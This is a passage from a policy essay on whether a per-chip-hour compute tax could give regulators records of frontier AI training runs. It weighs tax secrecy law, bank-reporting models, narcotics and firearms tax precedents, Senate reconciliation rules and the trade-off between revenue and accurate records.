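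California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and the largest developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. Developers usually have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. California's law does not require developers to state how much compute they used to train a model, even though the duty to report depends on that number.

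US federal testers get access to models rather than compute figures. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 Lawfare analysis called the result a de facto licensing system. The Commerce Department had used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

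The United States came close to collecting compute figures directly. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report quarterly on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large clusters. The reports would have covered work planned for the next six months, which a tax return would not, as well as work under way. An earlier proposal, from January 2024, would have made cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to American customers. Neither rule was final when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for both.

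Members of Congress have since put forward replacements. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains rules much like California's and would use licensed private auditors to check whether developers obey them. The draft lists ten items for the public report on a new frontier model, but compute is not one of them.

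Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would go further on testing. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* proposes mandatory tests before release, led by the National Security Agency, and a public registry of frontier models. A separate bill in the same package would make data centres report their electricity and water use to their states. The states would pass the figures to the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency, which would publish them every year and could fine operators for false reports. A new data centre would have to report its expected use at least 180 days before opening, so officials would know about a large site well before it could owe any tax on computing.

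| What an overseer needs to know | Quarterly compute-tax return | Direct duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds large amounts of compute | Yes | US proposal of September 2024, never final |
| Where it is | Yes, if firms report each site | The same US proposal; Warner's energy reports, in part |
| How much compute a training run took | Only if the return lists jobs | EU notification and documents; Beyer's bill |
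| Which runs are planned or under way | No plans, and current runs only in part | EU notification; US proposal of September 2024 |
| What a model can do | No | EU evaluations; California's public reports; US voluntary testing |
| Whether something has gone wrong | No | EU, California and New York incident reports |

### What a tax would add

A tax on computing time would cover more companies than any of these laws. A training run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on H100-type chips takes about 62 million chip-hours, which cost about $125 million to rent, but it falls below California's threshold. On a tax return, it would be one of the largest entries in the country. Beyer's bill exempts fully open-source models, and the EU's duties apply to models placed on the European market. A tax on chip-hours would not need either limit. However, many of the extra entries, such as a video site's recommendation system,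 would be of no interest to a safety regulator.

The outside check on developers' own figures is probably more useful. Suppose a lab decides that its new model took 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and so reports nothing to California. Its cloud providers' tax filings show that it used 140 million chip-hours for training over the same months, enough for about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The lab may have a good explanation, such as failed experiments or several smaller models, but the regulator would have a specific discrepancy to ask about, which it would not have today.

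A tax also brings financial penalties, but these add less than one might expect. A firm that hid the whole 69-day run would owe $6.7 million at $0.20 per chip-hour, plus $5 million if the fine for fraud were 75 per cent of the tax. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. The Obernolte and Trahan draft has the same maximum but counts each day as a separate violation, so a 69-day breach could cost $69 million. For a large company, a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover could be far more. A tax office also routinely checks returns against other people's records, whether or not it suspects anything, and a new safety regulator may lack that routine.

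### Tax secrecy

In the United States, section 6103 of the tax code makes tax returns and "return information" confidential by default. Congress passed it in 1976, after the Watergate scandal and White House efforts to harass people on its "enemies list", according to the appeals-court opinion in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (Edwards, 2026). Return information covers almost anything the IRS receives or prepares in connection with a return, including a taxpayer's identity, receipts and assets. A list of a lab's chips and training jobs would almost certainly qualify.

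The law has many exceptions. The IRS can disclose records for some criminal investigations and court proceedings, in response to terrorism or an emergency, and to find fugitives. None of these would let an AI safety agency read returns as part of its routine work.

Investigators of crimes outside tax law need a federal judge's order to see what a taxpayer filed with the IRS, but a written request may be enough for information the IRS got from somebody else. A cloud provider's report on a lab's chip-hours would therefore be easier to obtain than the lab's own return, which is another reason to require the provider to report. However, the request has to concern a federal crime, and training a large model without telling anyone is not a federal crime.

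A less familiar exception in section 6103 would suit a safety regulator much better. It lets any federal agency see the records of federal alcohol, tobacco and firearms taxes if its official duties require them. Those taxes have their own part of the tax code, subtitle E. If Congress put a compute excise there, a federal AI safety agency might be able to read the returns without a new exception. The returns would be secret by default if the excise went in subtitle D, with the fuel taxes.

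Congress could also write a new exception, as it did to let health-insurance marketplaces check applicants' incomes. The agency that received the data would have to store it securely, limit access and keep a log of requests. Labs could consent to disclosure, too. Mortgage lenders already ask borrowers to let the IRS confirm their income, and the government could ask for similar consent from any lab that wanted a federal contract.

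Published tax statistics would help a safety regulator less than in most industries. The IRS can publish totals that do not identify a taxpayer, but a state might have only two or three large compute providers, and a total for that state could let each of them work out a competitor's chip-hours.

British tax secrecy rules are similar. The Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 forbids officials of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) to disclose information they hold, with exceptions that include consent, a court order and disclosure for HMRC's own functions. An official who wrongly reveals information about an identifiable person or company can go to prison for up to two years.

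HMRC, the UK tax authority, may disclose taxpayer information to carry out its functions, but the UK Supreme Court read that exception narrowly in 2016. A senior tax official had told journalists, off the record, about a company that promoted film-investment schemes. The court rejected HMRC's argument that good relations with the press helped it to collect tax. HMRC would have at least as much trouble arguing that AI safety was one of its functions. Other statutes let HMRC pass information to criminal investigators and the intelligence services, but a British AI regulator outside those groups would need a new law to receive it.

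### The immigration cases

A dispute over immigration has shown how closely American courts hold the government to the wording of section 6103. In April 2025, the IRS agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, find people under criminal investigation for staying after a final removal order. ICE sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million names, and the IRS returned the last known addresses of 47,289 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026).

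A valid request must include the taxpayer's name and address, the tax period, the law under investigation and the specific reason the information may be relevant. The IRS's procedure accepted any five- or nine-digit number in place of a zip code, and some of the entries it matched had "Unknown Address" in the address field. The law also limits disclosure to officials who are "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation, but the IRS sent all of its responses to a single ICE employee.

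The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on two separate challenges. In February 2026, Edwards held that the agreement between the agencies was probably lawful as written, because the statute lets the IRS supply an address in response to a valid request. On 8 September 2026, another panel of the court upheld an order against the procedure the IRS had actually used. It found that the IRS had probably broken the law by not requiring a real address and by not limiting disclosure to the officials working on each case. The government objected that the order hindered law enforcement, which Judge Cornelia Pillard called "a gripe with Congress, not the court" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*).

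A court in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE from using the addresses it received. The government appealed, and at a hearing in October 2026 the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's returns, as Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports. The Treasury's inspector general for tax had already found that the agreement did not meet the requirements for keeping taxpayer data confidential, according to Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says*.

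A safety regulator that relied on the same exception would face the same conditions. It could ask about a lab it already suspected of a crime, but it could not search the returns for labs it had never heard of, even though finding them is one of the main reasons for taxing everyone's compute. Sending the records on an ongoing basis to one analyst, who sorted them and passed them to colleagues, would probably also be unlawful.

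There is also a case for keeping tax records secret. In FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, Nina Olson, who runs the Center for Taxpayer Rights, one of the groups that sued, argues that trust in the tax system depends on protecting taxpayers' information. AI labs might likewise report less honestly on their tax returns if doing so honestly could get them into trouble.

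The earlier example of hidden compute shows how large this effect might be. At a tax of $0.05 per chip-hour and a 30 per cent chance of detection, hiding the 69-day run cost the lab about $0.9 million more than reporting it. Suppose an honest return would also trigger a safety review that delayed the model at a cost of $5 million, and a lab caught hiding the run would face the same review. Hiding would then avoid an expected $3.5 million in delay costs, leaving the lab about $2.6 million ahead. A tax low enough to encourage honest reporting might no longer do so once the safety regulator could read the returns.

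This objection is weaker when someone else files the same figures, because a cloud provider, for example, has less to lose from its customer's safety review than the customer does. The objection still mostly holds for a company that trains on its own chips.

### Reports designed to be shared

Banks file a different kind of report, which Congress intended from the start for other agencies to use. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks report cash transactions above $10,000, and regulations under the Act also require them to report suspicious ones. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, keeps the reports in a database. Under the Act, the reports are meant to help criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and the Treasury must make them available to other agencies on request. Many investigators can search the database themselves, so they can use it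 to find new suspects as well as to check on people they already suspect.

Bank reports also arrive sooner than a quarterly tax return. A bank has 15 days to report a large cash transaction and usually 30 days to report a suspicious one after first noticing it.

In the United States, Form 8300 falls under both tax law and the Bank Secrecy Act. A car dealer, for example, has to file it after receiving more than $10,000 in cash. Congress created this duty in 1984 as part of the tax code, so section 6103 restricted who could see the forms. Congress later loosened those restrictions, and in 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act added a matching duty to the Bank Secrecy Act. The dealer still files a single form, which now counts as a report to both the IRS and FinCEN.

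A compute law could copy this arrangement. A provider would file one report of its large jobs, which would serve both the tax authority and the safety regulator. Heim and colleagues similarly propose giving compute providers the kinds of duties that banks already perform for governments, such as keeping records, checking identities and blocking illicit payments.

In this arrangement, the regulator would get its information from the reporting law rather than the tax. The tax would still make a second agency check the figures and give it a financial reason to do so. No tax office would check Warner's energy reports, which would go from data centres to the states and then to the energy and environment agencies.

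Sharing the records also has drawbacks. Banks file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, partly to protect themselves, and investigators never follow up on most of them. Compute reports would come from far fewer companies, so volume should be a smaller problem. Leaks could be a larger one, because competitors and foreign spies would want a register of the biggest clusters and training runs. In 2020, journalists published findings from more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports, and a FinCEN official later went to prison for disclosing reports to a reporter. Leaks can happen even under strict secrecy rules. In 2024, an IRS contractor received a five-year sentence for leaking the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans.

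Lawmakers can also block the use of information that a safety agency already holds. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan would set up a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models and work with companies. One clause would bar any government from using information that a company gave the centre during this work to regulate the activity described in that information. Developers might share more on those terms. But if the same clause covered compute reports sent to the centre, the centre could know that a lab had tripled its training compute and be unable to act on it.

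### Who could read the records

Most tax auditors are accountants. They could match a cloud bill to a payment, but few would know whether 40 per cent utilisation was plausible for a given job, or whether a log showed one training run or three. The IRS employs specialists, such as engineers who value oil reserves, where a tax depends on technical facts. It could also hire people who understand data centres, as the British excise office once trained its own chemists.

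The IRS would be recruiting at a disadvantage. It lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, its internal watchdog. Faivre and Cen point out that governments often struggle to compete with private companies for AI talent, and that the tools for auditing AI are at an early stage.

The IRS can use outside experts in its audits, within limits. In 2014, it hired a law firm to help audit Microsoft, which led to complaints in Congress. Since 2019, outside contractors have been allowed to evaluate a company's records for the IRS but not to question its witnesses under oath. An engineer from a safety agency could advise on a compute-tax audit in much the same way. Under Section 6103, the IRS could show the engineer whatever the audit required, but the engineer could not share it with the safety agency.

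A joint team would therefore need a mix of skills and a law that let information travel in both directions. In the California example, an accountant could trace the 140 million chip-hours to invoices, and a hardware engineer could compare them with the provider's power and activity logs. Someone who had trained large models would then have to judge whether failed experiments could explain the gap, and would probably want to question the lab's engineers. That questioning is the step most likely to reveal what the lab had built, but an auditor concerned only with the tax might never need to do it, because failed experiments use taxable chip-hours too.

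The team could be fairly small, since a few large providers would file most of the figures, but its members would be expensive. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would let the new centre pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, and would remove a limit of 15 special appointments at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for three years and let the centre charge large developers fees to recover its costs. The centre could therefore pay for such experts without a compute tax.

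## Using tax law to regulate: narcotics, firearms and Congress

Congress could pass an ordinary law that creates the new centre, funds it and makes AI labs report their compute, without taxing anything. It has regulated through taxes mostly when something blocked the ordinary law. The obstacle was usually the Constitution a century ago, but today it is more often the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of delaying a vote by refusing to end debate.

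The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. States have general authority over health and safety, so California didn't need a tax to make AI developers report. Congress has to base each law on a listed power, such as taxing or regulating commerce between states. In the early twentieth century the Supreme Court read the commerce power narrowly but the taxing power more broadly. In 1904 it upheld a tax of 10 cents a pound on margarine coloured to look like butter, 40 times the rate on plain margarine, and refused to consider why Congress had set it so high.

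The Court did limit this use of the taxing power. In 1918 it struck down a federal ban on shipping goods made with child labour, so Congress imposed a 10 per cent tax on the profits of firms that employed children. In 1922 the Court struck that down too, as a penalty that only looked like a tax. An employer owed the full 10 per cent whether he employed 500 children for a year or one child for a day. The Court also objected that the law let Labor Department officials inspect factories alongside tax officials. A tax per chip-hour would avoid the first objection because it rises with use. But letting a safety agency inspect data centres under a tax law would closely resemble the factory inspections the Court objected to.

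### A one-dollar tax on narcotics

Under the Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914, anyone who imported, sold or dispensed opium, cocaine or drugs made from them had to register with the tax collector and pay $1 a year. Dealers could trade the drugs only using order forms from the Treasury, and had to keep the forms for two years. The Act also specified who outside the tax office could inspect the forms, including state and local drug officials.

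Prosecutors found the records useful. In a case against a Memphis doctor and a druggist who supplied morphine to people addicted to it, the government could show that the druggist had ordered about 30 times as much of the drug as an average competitor.

Doctors did not need order forms to supply patients in the course of their professional practice, but the Treasury argued that this did not cover keeping an addicted patient supplied. In March 1919, the Supreme Court upheld the Act by five votes to four because its rules had a "reasonable relation" to collecting the tax. It accepted the Treasury's view of professional practice the same day, in the Memphis case. Federal agents then prosecuted doctors and closed the clinics that cities had opened for addicted people. Congress had voted for a $1 tax and some paperwork, but within a few years officials were enforcing the Act as a near-ban on treating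 addiction with the drugs themselves.

### The $200 tax on machine guns and silencers

Congress passed the National Firearms Act of 1934 in response to gang violence during Prohibition. The act covers machine guns, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, silencers, and a few other weapons, but not ordinary handguns. Attorney General Homer Cummings told a House committee that banning machine guns outright might raise a constitutional question, whereas a tax was easily within the law. Judge James Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas noted in an August 2026 *Memorandum Opinion and Order* that a law based on the commerce power would almost certainly have failed in 1934.

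For most of its history, the Act charged $200 each time someone made or transferred one of these weapons. In 1934, $200 was worth about $5,000 in today's money. Makers, importers and dealers also pay a yearly occupational tax, now $500 or $1,000.

To transfer a weapon, the owner applies to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), giving the weapon's serial number, calibre and barrel length. The buyer supplies fingerprints, a photograph and a home address, and sends a copy of the application to the local police chief. The buyer can't take the weapon until the ATF approves the transfer. A central registry lists every weapon with its owner's name and address. Breaking the rules is punishable by up to ten years in prison.

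The Act reached the Supreme Court in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937). A dealer who had not paid his occupational tax, then $200 a year, argued that it was really a penalty meant to suppress the trade. The Court replied that every tax regulates to some extent and that this one raised some revenue. Only 22 dealers had paid it in 1935, for a total of $4,400. The Court also approved the registration rules as an aid to collecting the tax.

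By that standard, even a tiny compute tax could support detailed returns. At a hundredth of a cent per chip-hour, the Virginia lab in the earlier example would owe $2,160 a month for its 21.6 million chip-hours.

Congress never raised the $200 tax to keep up with inflation. By 2025 it had lost about 96 per cent of its value and nearly all of its deterrent effect, but the application was as detailed as ever and the monitoring continued.

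### When registering meant confessing

The registry's first serious defeat came in *Haynes v. United States* (1968). Owners then had to register a weapon unless they had acquired it lawfully. The duty therefore fell mainly on people who had already broken the law, and the form amounted to a confession that police and prosecutors could read. The Supreme Court ruled that the government could not punish people for failing to register if they claimed their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves.

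Congress fixed the registry within the year. Since then, the person who makes, imports or transfers a weapon, not the person who possesses it, has had to register it. A new section, 5848, bars prosecutors from using registration information as evidence of an offence committed earlier or at the same time. The Supreme Court upheld the revised law in 1971.

AI companies could not use Haynes's defence, because the right against self-incrimination does not protect corporations. Congress might still want to copy the change it made to the firearms law after Haynes, and bar the use of a compute return as evidence of an earlier offence. A lab that had hidden one training run would then have less reason to hide the next, and a safety regulator could still use the return to decide which data centre to visit.

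### A registry without a tax

In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act cut the $200 tax to zero for silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and a miscellaneous group that includes pen guns. The change took effect on 1 January 2026. The tax still applies to machine guns and destructive devices, such as grenades. Congress kept the registration rules for all of these items.

Gun owners, manufacturers and associations filed the first lawsuit on the day President Trump signed the Act, and 15 states joined them. They argued that registration had been lawful only as a way to collect the tax and could not continue without it. On 5 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas agreed. Judge Hendrix wrote that a tax must raise at least some money, and that the power to tax cannot justify rules that help collect nothing. The plaintiffs could not have made this argument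 if the Act had set the tax at $1 instead of $0.

The government pointed to the occupational tax, which still raises money. Someone who repeatedly makes or transfers silencers may be running a business without paying it, and the registry can reveal that. Hendrix tested this claim against the ATF's figures. In 2025, people transferred 2,195,034 weapons covered by the Act, and the ATF rejected 691 applications, about 0.03 per cent, over problems with the occupational tax. Registered manufacturers had also made between 87.5 and 98.5 per cent of the weapons in each newly untaxed group between 2016 and 2020, so the ATF already knew about most of the businesses.

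Hendrix held that the registry could not support criminal enforcement of the occupational tax, because Section 5848, which Congress wrote in 1968 to save the registry, barred prosecutors from using registration information that way. He also borrowed the plaintiffs' example that, if a loose connection to some other tax were enough, Congress could use a $1 tax on grocers to justify fingerprinting anyone who wanted to buy broccoli.

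Finally, the government argued that Congress could require registration under its power over interstate commerce, which courts now read far more broadly than they did in 1934. Hendrix answered that Congress had never invoked that power for these rules, and that a court could not invoke it afterwards on Congress's behalf.

Other judges might disagree with Hendrix. After 1986 the government stopped accepting the tax on newly made machine guns, which civilians could no longer lawfully own. In 1994 the federal appeals court that covers Texas still upheld the rules for these guns, reasoning that the power to tax was "preserved, but unused" and that the commerce power also justified them. Hendrix considered the remarks about commerce outdated and not binding. He had newer support from the same court, which in 2026 ruled against the federal ban on home distilling, mainly because the ban raised no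 revenue.

The order protects only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers. But *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement* (Lickenbrock, 2026), written for the gun-control group Everytown, reported that the Justice Department let the deadline for pausing the order pass, and that the gun industry began selling silencers without registration for the first time in 92 years. Challenges in Missouri and Kentucky were still pending. In September, *Letter to AG Blanche Regarding Defense of National Firearms Act* (Office of Sen. Padilla, 2026) complained that the department had abandoned its duty to defend federal law. Sources told CBS News that the president himself had ordered the department not to appeal (*Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits*).

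On 9 October the department said it would stop enforcing the registration requirements beyond the plaintiffs. The ATF's director, quoted in *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (Durkin Richer, 2026), wanted to avoid a patchwork of rules across the country. Other federal gun laws and state restrictions still apply. A later administration could resume enforcing registration against anyone the court order doesn't protect, but the registry would by then have a gap.

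In this case, monitoring lasted only seven months after the tax fell to zero. It ended because a single trial judge ruled against it and the administration did not want to appeal.

### What a compute law would need

A compute tax that charged nothing for inference but still required reports on it would face the same kind of challenge. The government would have a better answer than the ATF had, because a lab could avoid tax by reporting training as inference, and a list of inference jobs would help officials check the tax due on training. But if Congress charged each data centre a flat annual fee, the government would be in the ATF's position, because nobody needs a list of jobs to collect a flat fee. Questions about a model's abilities would be hard to defend under either tax, since the answers don't affect what the lab owes.

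It would be safer for Congress to state that it is also regulating interstate commerce. Renting computing time to customers in other states is a clear example of such commerce. Congress regulated guns on this basis as early as 1938, when the Federal Firearms Act required licences for manufacturers and dealers who shipped guns across state lines. The laws that grew out of that act don't depend on any tax.

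This leaves little constitutional reason to oversee AI through the tax code, since Congress can probably require labs to report their training runs without a tax. The remaining reason to use a tax is the number of votes needed to pass the law.

### Reconciliation

Faivre and Cen see a significant advantage in taxing AI because Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority. It can do this through budget reconciliation, which limits Senate debate to 20 hours and so prevents a filibuster. The House and Senate must first agree on a budget resolution, in which they instruct particular committees to change spending or revenue. The Senate passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act this way by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

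The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, keeps senators from adding unrelated provisions to such a bill. Congress adopted it in 1985. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose budget effect is "merely incidental" to its other purposes. The presiding officer normally follows the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest of the bill proceeds.

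A large budget effect does not guarantee that a provision will survive reconciliation. In 2021 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour would add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. The parliamentarian still advised that the increase broke the Byrd rule, presumably because it was mainly a wage regulation. A year later, a wage requirement did survive as a condition of a tax credit, when Congress used reconciliation to make some clean-energy credits five times larger for projects that paid prevailing local wages and hired apprentices.

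The gun tax went through the same test. Republicans had wanted to take silencers and some other weapons out of the registration system altogether, but the parliamentarian advised that this broke the Byrd rule. The deregulation came out of the bill and the tax cut stayed in, according to *Federal Judge Strikes Down NFA Registration for Suppressors and SBRs*, an article for gun owners. Courts had treated registration as part of collecting a tax for 88 years, but repealing it was not enough of a budget measure under the Senate's rules.

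The supporters of repeal got most of what they wanted anyway. In a letter from the Office of Rep. Clyde to the Justice Department, the signatories say they cut the tax to end registration, and compare this with the health-insurance penalty that Congress had earlier set at zero. Smith (2026) claims credit, as the 2025 Act's author, for removing the tax that had justified the paperwork, in *Working Families Tax Cuts Delivers a Massive Win for the Second Amendment*.

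Supporters of a compute registry have reason to worry about this sequence, because a registry that rested only on a tax could lose its legal basis if a simple majority set the rate to zero. Repealing a reporting duty based on the commerce power would normally take 60 votes in the Senate.

### Which parts might pass

The Byrd rule treats the terms of revenue collection as part of the budget if they change how much the government collects. That should help reporting requirements that catch tax evasion qualify. In 2021, Congress used reconciliation to make payment apps report sellers who received more than $600 a year. The previous threshold was $20,000 and 200 sales. Official estimates put the extra revenue at about $8 billion over ten years. The 2025 Act restored the old threshold, again by simple majority.

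Congress has also paired a charge with an order to improve measurement. In 2022, a reconciliation act imposed a charge on methane that oil and gas companies release above a set level. It also ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise its reporting rules so that the companies' figures reflected actual measurements. The EPA, which regulates these emissions and holds the data, issued the new rules in 2024. Up to that point, the policy had worked largely as supporters of the side-route argument would hope. But in 2025 Congress postponed the charge until 2034, and the EPA then proposed to suspend the reports until the same year.

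A proposal to share tax records can also pass Congress if it saves money. A 1990 reconciliation act let the Department of Veterans Affairs check the incomes of people claiming means-tested pensions against tax records, which cut spending on benefits. Letting a safety agency read compute tax returns would save the Treasury little or nothing.

Nobody can be sure how the parliamentarian would treat a compute tax, because the public rarely sees detailed reasons for her advice. These precedents suggest the following division.

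| Part of the scheme | Effect on the budget | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per chip-hour | Raises revenue | Stays |
| Compute providers' reports to the IRS | Reduce evasion | Probably stay |
| Approved meters and logs | Make the tax more accurate | Probably stay |
| A label on each job as training or inference | Changes the tax only if the two rates differ | Depends on the rates |
| Money for auditors and engineers | Spends money | Probably stays |
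| Lower rate for labs that let a safety agency see their returns | Reduces revenue | Uncertain |
| General right for a safety agency to read returns | Little or none | Probably falls |
| Duty to test models or report incidents | Little or none | Falls |

The parts most likely to survive come from the first three links in the argument from tax to oversight: a measured base, records and audits. The fourth link, access for a safety body, is the most vulnerable.

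The lower rate is an attempt to avoid that problem. Like the clean-energy credits, it would make access a condition that firms could accept or refuse. If the ordinary rate were $0.20 per chip-hour and the rate for labs that agreed to share were $0.10, agreeing would save the lab about $3.3 million on the 69-day training run on 20,000 chips. A lab that expected a safety review to cost it $5 million would refuse and pay the full rate, so the agency might see other labs' returns but not the ones it most needed.

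### The 2025 ban on state AI laws

Members of Congress tried something similar with AI in 2025, in the same bill that cut the gun tax. The House version, passed in May, would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most of their AI laws. As a plain ban, this provision had almost no effect on the budget, so it would probably have been removed in the Senate under the Byrd rule.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of certain funds would have to suspend their AI laws. An early draft appeared to put an existing $42 billion broadband programme at risk. After the parliamentarian asked for changes, Cruz tied the condition to a new $500 million fund, which allowed the ban to stay in the bill.

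The Senate then removed the ban in an ordinary vote on 1 July, by 99 votes to 1, after governors and state legislators of both parties had objected and a compromise to shorten it to five years had failed. The ban's drafting had got it past the parliamentarian, but also meant that senators had to decide on a major AI policy inside a tax and spending bill of several hundred pages. A compute-monitoring scheme in a budget bill could meet the same resistance, including from senators who would support it as a separate law.

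### Oversight in disguise

The wider objection is that legislators who vote for a tax on chip-hours have consented to raising money, but may not have considered whether the government should keep a register of training runs, especially if the Treasury writes the reporting rules later. AI companies would have had no proper chance to argue against the register, and the public would have had no chance to ask who would read it. The Harrison Act shows why this objection is serious. Doctors could reasonably read its text as protecting their practice, but Treasury officials and a closely divided court used it to ban prescribing for addiction.

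Disguising regulation as a tax also makes the oversight easier to attack. When Congress rewrote the National Firearms Act in 1968, the Supreme Court had been reading the commerce power broadly for decades, but Congress did not invoke that power for the registration rules. If Congress had said that the registry also served public safety and regulated commerce, Hendrix could not have dismissed the commerce argument as an afterthought.

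Supporters can reply that a tax law does not have to hide its regulatory purpose. Taft told his audience in Denver that the corporation tax would produce information as well as money. The full title of the Harrison Act mentions registration before the tax. The Supreme Court has never required revenue to be a tax's only purpose, and *Sonzinsky* upheld a tax that was plainly meant to restrict a trade. In a 2026 tariff case, the Court observed that when Congress deals with both taxing and regulating, it does so "separately and expressly". A compute law could follow that pattern. One part would set the tax and the returns needed to collect it. Another, based on the commerce power, would require reports of large training runs, name the agency that receives them and say what it may do with them.

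Stating both purposes openly would answer most of the objection about consent and make the law safer in court. It would also make reconciliation harder, because a senator who wanted to strike the reports could quote the bill to argue that the revenue was incidental. Sponsors would be tempted to describe a safety measure as a tax measure so that they needed nine or ten fewer votes.

Lawmakers could instead split the scheme into two bills. The tax, the providers' reports and the auditors could go through reconciliation, while the safety agency's access and its power to act went into an ordinary bill that needed 60 votes in the Senate. If the second bill failed, the IRS would have good records of compute that the agency could not read. If it passed, Congress would have approved the agency's access in a vote about AI oversight. That access could continue even if a later Congress cut the tax to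 zero, provided the second bill also required the reports independently of the tax.

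## When revenue and safety pull apart

If Congress split the scheme into two bills, the committees that write tax law would set the rate. They would probably judge a rate by how much money it raised, but the rate that raises the most may produce poor records.

### Three aims for one tax

A government might tax compute to raise money, to make firms pay for harm they cause, or to find out who is running large amounts of computing, and each aim calls for a different tax.

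A government that mainly wants revenue needs a broad tax base that doesn't shrink much once compute is taxed. It can tax ordinary cloud customers along with AI labs, and it can accept official estimates instead of meter readings.

A corrective tax should equal the harm an activity does to other people, and that harm is very hard to estimate for AI. Suppose a training run uses 33 million chip-hours and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $10 million, so the right tax is about $0.30 per chip-hour. If the chance is 1 in a million, the right tax is $0.003. A weather model trained on the same chips for the same time might warrant no tax at all. To choose between these rates, officials would have to know what the model could do, which they can't learn from a compute-tax return.

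A tax designed for monitoring has to cover every large user of compute, at a rate low enough that escaping the tax isn't worthwhile. It can exempt small users, and it succeeds if the tax returns are accurate, even if it raises very little.

| | Revenue | Correction | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should pay | As many firms as possible | Whoever causes the harm | The largest users of compute |
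| Best rate | The one that raises the most | The expected harm per unit | Too low to be worth escaping |
| A firm uses less compute | A loss | A success, if harm falls too | Neither, if the firm reports it |
| An estimate replaces a meter | Fine, if the money comes in | Fine, if the estimate follows the harm | A failure |

A higher tax on compute can raise more revenue while leaving the government with records of less of it. Suppose the firms in a country use 10 billion chip-hours a year, about what 1.1 million accelerators would supply running nonstop. At a tax of $0.05 per chip-hour, every firm reports in full and the government collects $500 million. At $0.20, firms hide 30 per cent of their chip-hours or move them abroad, so the government collects $1.4 billion but has records of only 7 billion chip-hours. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how AI firms would respond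 to such a tax.

A finance ministry would prefer the higher rate because it nearly triples the tax's revenue, but a safety regulator would lose sight of 3 billion chip-hours, enough for 90 training runs of 33 million chip-hours each. At $0.20 per chip-hour, the tax would raise as much as it did at $0.05 even if three-quarters of all chip-hours disappeared from the tax base.

The rate that raises the most money may be higher still. Suppose that above $0.05, reported hours fall in a straight line through the two points in the example. For a rate of *t* dollars, revenue is then

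*t* × (1.1 − 2*t*) × 10 billion,

which peaks at $0.275.

| Tax per chip-hour | Chip-hours reported | Chip-hours missing | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 10 billion | None | $100 million |
| $0.05 | 10 billion | None | $500 million |
| $0.20 | 7 billion | 3 billion | $1.40 billion |
| $0.275 | 5.5 billion | 4.5 billion | $1.51 billion |

Raising the tax from $0.20 to $0.275 would bring in about another $110 million and remove another 1.5 billion chip-hours from the records. These hidden hours would come mostly from companies that own their data centres, including some of the largest AI developers, because a firm that rents chips has a provider that reports the same hours.

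### Why most economists dislike the idea

Economists who study AI taxes tend to start from the worry that wages will stop supporting the state. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages could raise, as a share of national output. If *α* is the share of output that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how strongly people change their hours of work when their pay changes, the maximum is

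(1 − *α*) ÷ [1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)].

If *ε* is 0.5 and capital's share of output is 40 per cent, a wage tax could raise at most 46 per cent of output. If capital's share were 90 per cent, the maximum would be under 10 per cent.

They nevertheless advise against taxing compute for now, based on a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. It showed that, under certain conditions, a government should not tax the things firms use to make other things. Suppose a drug company can test a compound with $100 of computing or $105 of laboratory work. A 10 per cent tax raises the price of the computing to $110, so the company switches to the laboratory. The test then uses $5 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would have raised money without changing how the company did its tests.

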